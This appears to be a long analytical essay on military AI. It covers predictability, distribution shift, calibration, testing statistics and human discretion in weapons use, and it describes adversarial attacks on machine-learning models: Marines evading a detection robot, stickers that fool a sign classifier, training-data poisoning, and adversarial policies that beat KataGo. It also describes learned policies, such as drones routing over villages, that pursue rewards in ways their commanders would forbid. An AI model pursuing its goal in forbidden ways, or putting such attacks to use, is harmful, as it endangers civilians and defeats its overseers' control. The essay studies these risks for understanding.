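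The Air Force could learn more from its experiments by having some teams use the software first and others second, and by also testing experienced staff on familiar problems. It could also put subtle faults in a few plans and count how many the officers caught when they had one minute, five minutes or twenty. For the Iran war, it would help to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected. If reviewers rejected one target in ten, they were probably still exercising judgement at that speed. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the list was excellent or that nobody was really checking it, and only an independent review of a sample of targets could show which.

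## Can a commander predict a weapon that uses machine learning?

A commander who can't correct a weapon in time has to know beforehand what it will do. This is possible with older weapons, at least in principle, because they follow written rules, although some Aegis operators struggled to see how their system's rules interacted. A weapon that has learned to recognise its targets has no such rules for a commander to read.

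### From training images to a decision to fire

Suppose engineers want a drone to recognise tanks. They train a model on thousands of labelled aerial photographs of tanks, trucks and tractors, then measure how often it is right on a test set of photographs they kept out of the training.

In flight, the model turns the camera's pixels into a raw score for each type of vehicle, then converts the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides the result by the total:

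confidence in "tank" = e^(tank score) / (e^(tank score) + e^(truck score) + e^(tractor score))

If the raw scores are 4, 2 and 1, the model's confidence is 84% for a tank, 11% for a truck and 4% for a tractor. The drone attacks if someone has set its firing threshold at 80%, but keeps looking if they have set it at 90%.

The crew can read the threshold but can't tell how the model arrived at 84%. It may have relied on the gun barrel, or on the churned mud that happened to surround most of the tanks in the training photographs. If the model fails on snow, nobody can find that out by reading the program, because nobody wrote that failure into it. Engineers have tools that highlight which pixels influenced a particular answer. These can help explain a mistake afterwards, but they don't identify all the mistakes the model will make in the future.

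A higher threshold prevents some wrong attacks but makes the drone miss more tanks. In the invented figures below, the test set contains 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, while the road the drone later patrols has 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles.

| | Threshold 80% | Threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks attacked in the test | 450 | 350 |
| Other vehicles attacked in the test | 10 | 2 |
| Share of test attacks that are wrong | 2% | 0.6% |
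| Tanks attacked on the road | 90 | 70 |
| Other vehicles attacked on the road | 198 | 40 |
| Share of road attacks that are wrong | 69% | 36% |

The model performs as well on the road as it did in the test, but it makes far more wrong attacks because most of the traffic is harmless. Patriot had the same problem in 2003. A commander who knew only the test result would expect far fewer wrong attacks.

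### Being right and being predictable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of predictability in military AI, distinguishes two senses of "predictable". A system is technically predictable if it performs a task as accurately as it did in testing or earlier use, which is close to what engineers call reliability. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A system can be technically predictable without being operationally predictable. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) draws on this distinction.

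A commander can have more control over a less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. For example, one model might misidentify 5% of vehicles, but only in snow, while another misidentifies 2% with no pattern that anyone can find. The commander can avoid all of the first model's errors by not using it when it snows, but he cannot predict when the second will be wrong.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, also include correct but surprising results in what they call the predictability problem. A drone might correctly identify and destroy an enemy headquarters but still dismay its commander, if the headquarters was across a border where he had hoped to avoid fighting.

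Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, says that commanders need to know what will fall within a weapon's target profile, including objects they don't intend to hit, but don't need to be programmers. A Phalanx crew can describe the target profile in terms of speed and angle. For the tank-hunting drone, the profile is "anything that scores above 80%", which is accurate but barely helps a commander predict which objects those will be.

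Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that predictability depends partly on the surroundings and on how well the users understand the system, so it is neither static nor universally measurable. A manufacturer therefore can't give a weapon a single predictability rating that holds for every user and setting. The engineer who chose the training photographs may foresee a failure that would surprise a soldier with two days' instruction.

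### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which people use it. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition initially relied on data from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, staff tried to use Maven to track refugees, but it wasn't much help until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI took this story from a podcast and gives no error rates.

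Bloomberg published accuracy figures for the Maven software in 2024. Analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and in snow Maven's figure fell below 30%. These figures are old by the standards of the field and are weak evidence of how the software performs now. They still show that a change of weather can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model already in use for serious work.

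Officers can see snow, so if they know that a model does badly in it, they can stop relying on the model when it snows. They are less likely to notice that a supplier has changed the camera, or that the pictures now come from a steeper angle. A model trained on bare tanks may also do worse once enemy crews weld metal cages over their tanks to protect against drones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of gradual decline after deployment among the problems that rules for older autonomous weapons were not designed to handle.

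### Confident mistakes

A model's confidence may stay high in unfamiliar conditions, so the firing threshold may not hold it back. Defense One described an example in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The US Air Force had trained an experimental program to find a missile in pictures that one sensor took at an oblique angle. Staff then gave it pictures of several missiles from another sensor that looked almost straight down. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence scores implied 90%.

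Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about nine out of ten answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A commander who allows ten attacks, each at 90% confidence, can expect about one mistake from a calibrated model. If the Air Force program had been choosing the targets, there would have been seven or eight mistakes. Requiring slightly more confidence might not have helped, because the program's wrong answers also had high scores.

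The formula for confidence explains part of this. The tank model has to divide 100% among tanks, trucks and tractors, even when the object is none of them. If a school bus produces raw scores of 3, 0 and −1, the model reports a tank with 94% confidence. This means only that the picture resembles the tanks in the training set much more than the trucks or tractors. Engineers can improve calibration by comparing the scores with results on new photographs and adjusting them, but the adjustment is reliable only in conditions similar to those in the photographs.

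Another solution is to add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. It might use the model's internal numbers to measure how far a new picture lies from the training pictures, and refer anything too distant to a person. If 20 out of 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones, it refers 19 unfamiliar objects and 49 familiar ones to the operator and misses one unfamiliar object. That would be a large improvement, but almost three-quarters of the warnings would be false alarms, and the operator might start dismissing them.

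The 95% figure comes from a test on unfamiliar objects that the engineers thought to include. If they tested the detector on buses and combine harvesters, they can't be sure what it would do with a fairground ride. Detectors therefore only reduce the problem of unfamiliar conditions.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI-enabled weapons to handle uncertainty as poorly as self-driving cars do. A reconnaissance drone that is uncertain can safely hold fire and take another look. An interceptor with four seconds left doesn't have time for that, so a warning that its target is unfamiliar may come too late to help.

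### Deliberate deception

An enemy will look for a model's weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days improving a robot's ability to detect people, using Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept along under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

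A human sentry would have recognized the trick and raised the alarm. The robot had learned what walking people look like, and the Marines exploited that without knowing anything about its software.

Attackers who do know the software can be more precise. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in positions calculated to make a particular model classify it as a speed limit sign. The stickers fooled the model in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. People could still see that it was a stop sign. The researchers had full access to the model, which an enemy might not have.

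An enemy may have more access to a model than its owner realises. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how developers save money by taking a large public model and retraining a small part of it for a military purpose. Anyone can download the same public model and search it for weaknesses, many of which will probably survive the retraining. An army can avoid this by building its own model from scratch, but that costs much more. ARI adds that an enemy who can tamper with the training data could make a model consistently classify civilian vehicles as military ones. Normal testing might not reveal this if the test data came from the same source.

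Predictability can also help the enemy. If a gun always fires at anything above a certain speed, its crew know what to expect, but an attacker who learns the rule can use cheap decoys to waste its ammunition. Feldman and colleagues propose developing several different models for the same task to make weapons harder to exploit. This makes sense, but each model would need its own tests, and commanders would have more behaviour to learn.

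### Learned behaviour

Besides training a model to identify objects, engineers can train a program to decide how to move or fight. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries many actions in a simulation and a scoring rule rewards good results. According to Feldman and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played 29 million games against itself during about 40 days of training.

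A later Go program gives the best evidence of how such training can leave gaps. KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained another program solely to beat it, and this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Amateurs can easily beat the new program, but it won by drawing KataGo into a kind of encirclement that KataGo repeatedly failed to detect. People then learned the method and used it successfully. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), members of the team and others tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

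Before this, anyone judging KataGo by its results would have thought it practically unbeatable. It had played an enormous number of games, but hardly any against an opponent who played like that. Go also has fixed rules and a board both players can see in full. War has neither, so a weapon would probably have more such gaps in its experience. But an attacker in war would have fewer chances to practise unless it captured a working copy of the weapon or built a good imitation.

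A learned policy can surprise a commander even without enemy interference. Holland Michel, quoted by Bode and Watts, warns that such systems may reach their goals in ways that are not "logical or reasonable by human standards". If the scoring rule rewards drones for destroying tanks and penalises them only for being shot down, they may learn to approach over villages, where there are fewer air defences. A commander who had foreseen this would have forbidden it. Holland Michel also warns that a system that keeps adjusting itself during a mission may develop behaviour that nobody has tested.

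### How many tests are enough?

An obvious response to all these problems is to test the weapon until everyone trusts it. Statistics shows how much testing this requires. If a weapon fails in a fraction p of its engagements, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

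(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3 / p when p is small

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate may still be as high as 1%, because a weapon that fails 1% of the time would pass such a test about one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at ten trials a day |
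|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

The last row is the failure rate in Scharre's example about friendly aircraft. Ruling out even that rate would take eight years of daily tests without a failure. If the weapon fails once, the testers need over 50% more tests to rule out the same rate.

These figures are favourable because they assume independent trials. Three hundred photographs of the same ten tanks on the same sunny morning are closer to ten trials than to 300. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If 290 trials took place in clear weather and ten in snow, all without a failure, the failure rate in snow could still be about 26%. An army would need 48 sets of 299 trials, or more than 14,000 in total, to rule out a 1% failure rate in every combination of four kinds of terrain,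 four kinds of weather and three times of day.

The calculation is even less useful against an enemy. The failure rate is an average over the situations that testers sampled, but an opponent who has discovered the cardboard box trick will use it every time.

Updates also make a weapon harder to predict. If engineers retrain the model with pictures of snow, it will probably do better in snow, but the retraining changes numbers that the model also uses in summer, so strictly speaking the old trials tested a different weapon. The engineers should run the new version on all the stored pictures, which is quick, but this checks only the recognition software. It would not reveal other problems, such as the camera icing up in flight. In a war where both sides change their equipment every few weeks, a model needs frequent updates to stay current, so no version builds up a long record.

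Simulation helps, since a computer can run 30,000 engagements overnight, but the results are reliable only if the simulation includes the conditions that make the real weapon fail. Generative AI, the kind of model that writes text or plans, is also harder to test because it may respond differently each time it meets the same situation. Cummings considers such models highly unsuitable for weapons, partly for this reason.

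Spazian and colleagues conclude that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against every problem it might meet. In a 2021 UNIDIR study of data problems, Holland Michel went further and called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong as a general claim, because the Air Force could well have foreseen that a new viewing angle would cause trouble. But the word does fit some failures, and it may be unfair to hold a commander responsible for a fault that nobody could have anticipated, even if everyone knew that the weapon would fail somehow.

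### Weapons that go looking for targets

Test results cover only the conditions tested, so it matters how many different conditions a weapon will meet. Bode and Watts studied this in loitering munitions such as the Harpy and catalogued 24 types that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as requiring a person to authorise each strike, and many let the operator call off an attack.

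Bode and Watts argue that these weapons have nevertheless made it harder to foresee where, when and against whom an army will use force. An operator may know that the munition will search for armoured vehicles but not which one it will find, or what will be beside that vehicle an hour later. They worry that human control may become "more nominal than meaningful".

Hardly any of this unpredictability came from machine learning. The study found references to AI for only two of the 24 types, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, and the evidence for the Kargu-2 included its maker's advertising. The Harpy looks for radar signals in frequency bands its users set in advance. They know the bands but still can't say which radar it will attack. The manufacturer advertises a flight time of nine hours, compared with the two and a half Scharre gave, so a lot can change on the ground before it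 strikes.

The Harpy's crew know what kind of target it will attack but not where. If a loitering munition uses machine learning to recognise targets, its crew may not know either precisely. Bode and Watts want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, which would remove the added uncertainty about what the weapon will attack. The uncertainty about where it will attack would remain, and for that they propose limits on area and duration.

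The evidence is limited to public information, much of it from manufacturers, and does not confirm when armies used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. The count of AI systems dates from 2023 and is surely too low now that Ukraine trains targeting models on battlefield data. Loitering can also increase control. If the communications link works, an operator can watch a house for half an hour and then decide not to attack, which is impossible with an artillery shell.

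The same reasoning suggests that machine learning would be easiest to trust in a weapon with a narrow task in a known place. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that older defensive weapons are easier to understand because they have a known location, users nearby and simple targets. A learned recogniser could work under similar restrictions. If a camera on a harbour wall had to distinguish explosive drone boats from fishing boats, engineers could film the harbour in all weathers for a year and test the model on tens of thousands of scenes. The enemy could still disguise a drone boat, but distribution shift would be a much smaller problem. Spazian and colleagues likewise think limited autonomy for specific tasks and conditions could be feasible and legal.

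A weapon that uses machine learning may disappoint commanders, who often want autonomy for distant places where nobody has been able to collect data. People will also want to reuse a recogniser that works well in one harbour, but it needs new tests in each new harbour, even if the boats look much the same.

### Soldiers are opaque too

Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, weighs the demand for explainable AI against the limits of human deliberation. Commanders cannot directly observe how a soldier's brain reaches a decision either, and soldiers who explain a decision afterwards may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with it. The crew of the USS Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending, and nobody could have predicted that error by questioning them beforehand about how they thought.

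Machine-learning models are in some respects easier to measure than people. Engineers can run a model through as many recorded scenes as they like, and they can preserve the exact version that failed and run it again. Nobody can put the same sergeant through 30,000 ambushes, and repeated trials would exhaust him or make him much better at them. A soldier's memory of a mistake also changes over time. For a well-defined task in familiar conditions, a thoroughly tested model may well be easier to predict than a frightened 19-year-old soldier.

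Commanders still know things about people that they cannot learn about a model from its test scores. Being human, they can imagine most of the mistakes their soldiers will make. A tired sentry at dusk may take a farmer's shovel for a rifle, and an officer can plan for that by posting two sentries or telling them that farmers work late. The officer is much less able to imagine which pattern of stickers will make a model mistake one road sign for another.

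People's skills also tend to carry over to similar tasks. A soldier who can recognise a tank in summer can usually recognise one in snow, and a brilliant Go player can normally see an encirclement that an amateur would notice. A commander can therefore infer a great deal about what a person can do from a few observations. A model's excellent performance on one set of pictures is weaker evidence of how it will perform on another, as Simpson's staff discovered.

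A soldier who doesn't recognise something can say so, even if nobody prepared him for it. People are often overconfident, and soldiers under fire may not stop to ask. But a commander who has spent six months with a platoon learns which soldiers ask too often or too rarely. Each update may also change a model's behaviour overnight, which doesn't usually happen with a platoon.

For a narrow task that engineers can test repeatedly, a commander may learn more about a model from the test statistics than he will ever know about a soldier. In a situation that nobody anticipated, he has better reason to expect sensible behavior from a soldier than from a model, though he may still be wrong.

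Armed forces could measure how well commanders predict a weapon's choices. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* lists developing standard metrics for grading predictability as one of Holland Michel's five recommendations. In a simple test, officers would see a series of new situations and predict, before each trial, whether the weapon will choose correctly. They could also make predictions about soldiers doing the same task. If they foresaw 70% of the soldiers' mistakes but only 20% of the model's, they would be less able to avoid the model's mistakes, even if it made fewer. If they did equally badly with both, the objection that models are uniquely opaque would be much weaker.

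## What is lost when no one can bend the rules?

Soldiers can be hard to predict too, and armies sometimes rely on that, because they want people who will depart from an order that no longer makes sense. An autonomous weapon takes some decisions away from them. Whether that is a loss depends on how often departing from orders helps and how often it does harm.

### Orders that no longer fit

Under mission command, superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. The U.S. Army's doctrine on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), justifies this approach on the grounds that no plan can cover everything and no single person has enough knowledge or time to make every important decision in a battle. The leader on the spot is often the first to see that the enemy has moved or that a road is impassable.

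The idea comes from Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the general staff in 1857. He thought no plan could be trusted beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. German leaders had to adapt to what they saw, even if this violated earlier instructions. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, says the Prussians adopted this approach mainly because armies had become too fast and too spread out for anyone to direct from the centre.

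Under mission command, the commander writes a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended result, known as the commander's intent, and subordinates may use their initiative only within it. The commander remains responsible for what they do. The Army also varies how much freedom subordinates get. Units crossing a river together need tight control, while units pursuing a beaten enemy need much less.

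In 2017, General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, gave the example of a young officer who has orders to seize Hill 101 in order to destroy the enemy, but finds the enemy on Hill 102 (Lopez, 2017, *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says*). Milley wanted the officer to take Hill 102 without calling back for permission, which would disobey the assigned task but serve its purpose. According to War on the Rocks, one of Milley's predecessors had already endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s.

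Officers can have other reasons to disobey. The War on the Rocks essay separates orders that would harm the mission from orders that are immoral and orders that seem to damage the political order or the national interest. Mission command justifies disobeying only the first kind. An officer who refuses to shoot prisoners may be doing the right thing, but the justification is a moral one.

Milley expected future units to be cut off from their headquarters for long periods, and such isolation is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. But he wanted officers who could act without asking and who understood the purpose of their task, and an autonomous weapon can only do the first. A drone programmed to attack vehicles on Hill 101 will search that hill, and if the enemy has left and refugees have arrived in trucks, it may attack the trucks. Its operators could program it to search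 a second hill too, but they would have to think of that beforehand.

Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, is more hopeful. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that the principles of mission command are a wise guide to using such weapons because they keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. These principles include competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. The argument seems right for the people who use the weapons, but the principles are harder to apply to the weapons themselves. Testers can measure a weapon's competence, but it is unclear what it would mean for a commander and a drone to share an understanding of why an objective matters.

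### Petrov's decision

Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow, where his job was to register American missile launches and report them to his superiors. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview with him, says that the protocol required the duty officer to rely on the computer's readings. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second of delay took time away from the leadership.

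Early on 26 September 1983, a siren went off and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later it reported a second missile, then three more, and changed its warning to "missile strike". Petrov told the Washington Post that he and his colleagues spent the first 15 seconds in shock, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

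He had several reasons for doubt. Another group of operators watching for launches had seen no missiles, though the protocol treated them only as a support service. The alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he wasn't sure a real launch could have passed them all under those conditions. He knew the system had flaws. He also thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles, according to an interview quoted in a document held by the National Security Archive.

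Less than five minutes after the alarm began, Petrov decided that it was false, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. He rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. If he was wrong, the first missiles would land within minutes. When nothing had happened after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right. A few days later, the army reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook.

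Some accounts, including the BBC's article, say that Petrov didn't tell his superiors, but the article also describes his phone call. Both can be true if the accounts mean that he didn't report an attack. According to Peace Magazine, an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so he couldn't have hidden the alarm, but he added a human opinion that it was wrong.

It is less clear that he prevented a nuclear war. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the many steps that remained before a launch. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the general staff would have had to validate it and arrange a conference call with the political and military leaders. If the leaders agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did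 not order a launch. The general staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

By this account, the most likely bad result of a wrong report from Petrov would have been a preliminary command, which would still have been alarming in the very tense autumn of 1983. The BBC thinks retaliation was almost certain. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, also believed that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig knows the procedure in more detail, but leaders can depart from procedure too, and nobody can know what these leaders would have done.

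Petrov also ran a warning system, not a weapon. No weapon would have fired automatically if he had stayed silent, so his case doesn't show what happens when a person loses control of an autonomous weapon. He could doubt the computer partly because Soviet strategy relied on enough missiles surviving an attack to strike back. If he had dismissed a real attack, his country would have lost warning time but probably not its ability to retaliate. A ship's crew with four seconds left has no similar fallback if it dismisses a real attack.

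The case is better evidence of how people reason when their instructions don't fit the situation. Petrov was suspicious because the computer reported such high confidence, and he asked what the Americans could hope to gain by launching only five missiles. Engineers could have written a rule to treat fewer than ten missiles as a probable error. But someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have opened an attack with nine missiles, which the system would have treated as a probable error.

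Having a person on duty was not enough to ensure a correct report. Petrov said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack. If he was right, the Soviet Union received a correct report partly because he happened to be on duty.

### Everything pointed the same way

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes one of his own decisions that went wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. His men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke was drifting along the ridge. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire.

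They fired at the wrong place. One Ranger suffered a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos concludes that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but should not have made the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat on the ground, he argues, people have to judge intent. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses the whole scene to decide which. Ramos thinks AI can't do this, however much data it has.

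His own story is awkward evidence for that, because an experienced leader with elite troops and air support made the kind of mistake that people fear from machines. But all his information supported the same conclusion, and a machine with the same reports would probably have fired too. A better sensor might have saved the two Rangers, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The story does show what a person adds after a mistake, since Ramos knew immediately that something terrible had happened and could be held to account for it. This is a reason to keep people responsible, but it doesn't show that they shoot the wrong people less often than machines do. To show that, Ramos would need error rates for soldiers and machines in similar fights, and he gives none. His claim that AI can never make such judgements also goes further than his examples, which mostly describe things that today's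 software does badly.

### Commanders who stop deciding and commanders who decide too much

Military writers often use the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to argue for speed. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) thinks they have misread John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who devised it. Boyd considered orienting the most important step, in which people use their experience, training and culture to make sense of what they have observed. An officer who misunderstands the situation will make mistakes sooner by going through the cycle quickly.

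Johnson argues that software is good at finding patterns in past data, but that an enemy tries to create situations that don't resemble the past. Commanders also have to decide what is worth fighting for and when restraint would work better than force, and these questions can't be settled with more data. Johnson doubts that people will keep making such judgments themselves if machines make the predictions, because of automation bias and because the software has already selected what officers see.

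He also thinks that armies can't contain the effects by using AI only for small tactical decisions. A shot at a border post may take only a second and still start a crisis. Boyd wrote that the faster rhythm of lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones. If machines speed up the lowest level a hundredfold, the generals and politicians above it can't speed up by nearly as much, and they may have to explain a battle they hadn't decided to fight.

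The point about the blurred boundary is convincing, especially after what officials said about the use of Maven in the Iran war. The argument about orientation is weaker, because people also misread situations. The Vincennes crew's extensive training and experience helped lead them to mistake an airliner for a fighter. Johnson admits that human decisions are far from perfect and claims only that people have "a sporting chance" of judging well. His article is theoretical and does not measure how much better that chance is.

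He uses Petrov as an example of an officer who pushed back, but describes him as a lieutenant who overrode a "nuclear launch directive". Petrov was a lieutenant colonel responding to a warning, not an order to launch, so his case is weak evidence about whether officers will refuse bad orders.

Johnson also worries that people at the top will make too many decisions. A general who can watch a platoon on live video will be tempted to direct it. A faculty member at the Army War College told Breaking Defense (2017) about four-star generals who asked for the radio frequency of a platoon they were watching on a drone feed. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, compare such a commander to a coach who becomes a chess player and moves the pieces himself.

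The general on the video link may know things that the platoon doesn't, such as that a ceasefire begins in an hour. But he sees only what the camera shows, and he can't direct 30 platoons at once. Johnson adds that young officers who never make difficult decisions won't learn how. When the enemy jams the link, a lieutenant who has had no practice must decide. The Air Force similarly moved decisions upwards in 2003, when it ordered Patriot batteries to ask before firing.

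Both fears are about the person nearest to the events losing discretion, either to a program, when people decide too little, or to a headquarters, when people decide too much. Autonomous weapons could make it more tempting to take that discretion away, because a general who distrusts his lieutenants may well prefer a machine that always goes to Hill 101.

Technology doesn't have to work this way. The article on AI and mission command argues that Western armies, with their tradition of delegating, could use AI to give junior leaders more information and therefore more freedom. It treats central control and delegation as two ends of a scale and argues that commanders should move along it as the mission requires. The War College scholar had also seen a general give a subordinate an area to work in and tell him to figure out the rest, and thought the difference between generals was largely a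 matter of personality.

Blame probably matters as well as personality. A subordinate's mistake can damage the commander's career, and officers who have suffered from this may become very controlling. A second scholar told Breaking Defense that an officer who is cut off may act on his own initiative and make a mistake that causes heavy casualties. If the Army then punishes him, other officers will learn to wait for orders, whatever the doctrine says.

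### What discretion costs

People who can depart from good orders can also use that freedom to commit crimes. Human discretion made the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam possible, and it also saved some of the intended victims. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers there. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

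A machine that reliably refused to fire on unarmed people would not have taken part in the My Lai massacre, a point close to Arkin's argument for machines without anger. But Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court martial convicted of murder, said that he had followed orders. If a commander had told armed drones that everyone in the village was an enemy, they would have followed that rule too, and none of them would have landed to protect the villagers, as the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did.

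Panic is more common. A nervous sentry fires at a noise made by goats, his neighbours assume he has seen an enemy, and within seconds the whole platoon is shooting. A machine that fires only at what its own sensors identify wouldn't join in because others were shooting, although it might still mistake a goat for a man for other reasons.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* accepts that people make mistakes and break laws, and says that the gap between what a commander wants and what happens is first of all a problem between humans. It still supports human oversight, partly because a court can punish a commander but not a robot. That is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but accountability is less comforting to the victims if a robot would have made fewer mistakes.

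Whether discretion reduces mistakes depends on how often the rules are wrong. Suppose a soldier notices and breaks the rules in half of the cases where following them would produce a bad result, but also wrongly breaks them in 2% of the other cases. A machine always follows the rules. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the machine and the soldier see equally well.

| Mistakes in 1,000 engagements | Rules are wrong in 20 | Rules are wrong in 100 |
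|---|---|---|
| Machine that always keeps the rules | 20 | 100 |
| Soldier follows a bad rule | 10 | 50 |
| Soldier breaks a good rule | 20 | 18 |
| Soldier's total | 30 | 68 |

The machine does better when the rules are wrong in 20 cases, and the soldier does better when they are wrong in 100. If u is the share of cases in which the rules are wrong, r the share of those that the soldier corrects, and w the share of the remaining cases in which he wrongly departs from the rules, discretion reduces mistakes when

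u × r > (1 − u) × w

With these figures, the soldier does better once the rules are wrong in just under 4% of cases. This fits Ramos's distinction between the open ocean, where a few rules cover nearly everything, and a city street, where they don't. If better training cut the soldier's wrongful departures from 2% to 0.5%, that threshold would fall to about 1%.

Mistakes differ in severity, which a simple count ignores. A soldier who wrongly holds fire may get himself or his friends killed. A false report of a nuclear attack could lead to millions of deaths if it were believed. An army might reasonably accept many small errors of discretion to keep one person who would question that report.

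### A pilot that never learned the rule

Machines can do things that human instructors forbid. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which computer programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning, and it was very good at firing its gun while the two aircraft flew almost head-on towards each other. American pilots are not allowed to practise such attacks because the aircraft could collide.

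The program's departure from the rules was useful in one sense. The rule it broke protects pilots in exercises, but in a real war an air force might be willing to risk a drone in a collision to destroy an enemy fighter, so the program had found a tactic that human habits had discouraged.

But the program didn't bend the rule, because it had never been given it. Milley's officer knows he was sent to Hill 101, understands why, and decides that he can now achieve that purpose somewhere else. The program would have made the same head-on attack against a colleague in a training exercise unless its engineers had penalised it. It also had exact information about its opponent's position, which a real pilot seldom has. Johnson lists AlphaDogfight among the narrow contests with fixed conditions that AI handles well, and contrasts them with questions such as when to step back from a crisis.

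The US military has since tested such programs in real aircraft. In 2023, programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over, but DARPA reported that they never needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights. It did not publish who won. The flights suggest that engineers can train a program to fly safely near people, which is an achievement after the head-on attacks of 2020. The flights didn't test whether the program could recognise when it should bend one of its rules.

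A more modest option is to let a machine abandon an attack it was ordered to make, but never start one it was ordered to avoid. Petrov's report and the F-15E officer's decision to steer his weapon away from a church were both departures of this kind. Such departures are usually easier to correct than a wrongful attack. This option would not help a ship's gun facing a real missile, and the enemy could exploit it. If drones turned back whenever they detected a red cross, some commander would soon have red crosses painted on ammunition trucks.

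## What happens when many autonomous weapons fail or interact at once?

If a red cross painted on an ammunition truck fools one drone, it will fool every drone that runs the same software. This is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once from one shared cause. The eight F-22s lost their computers this way because they all carried the same faulty code and crossed the date line together. Machines on opposing sides can also react to each other and produce a result that neither side wanted, even when they all work as designed.

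### A hundred operators or a hundred copies

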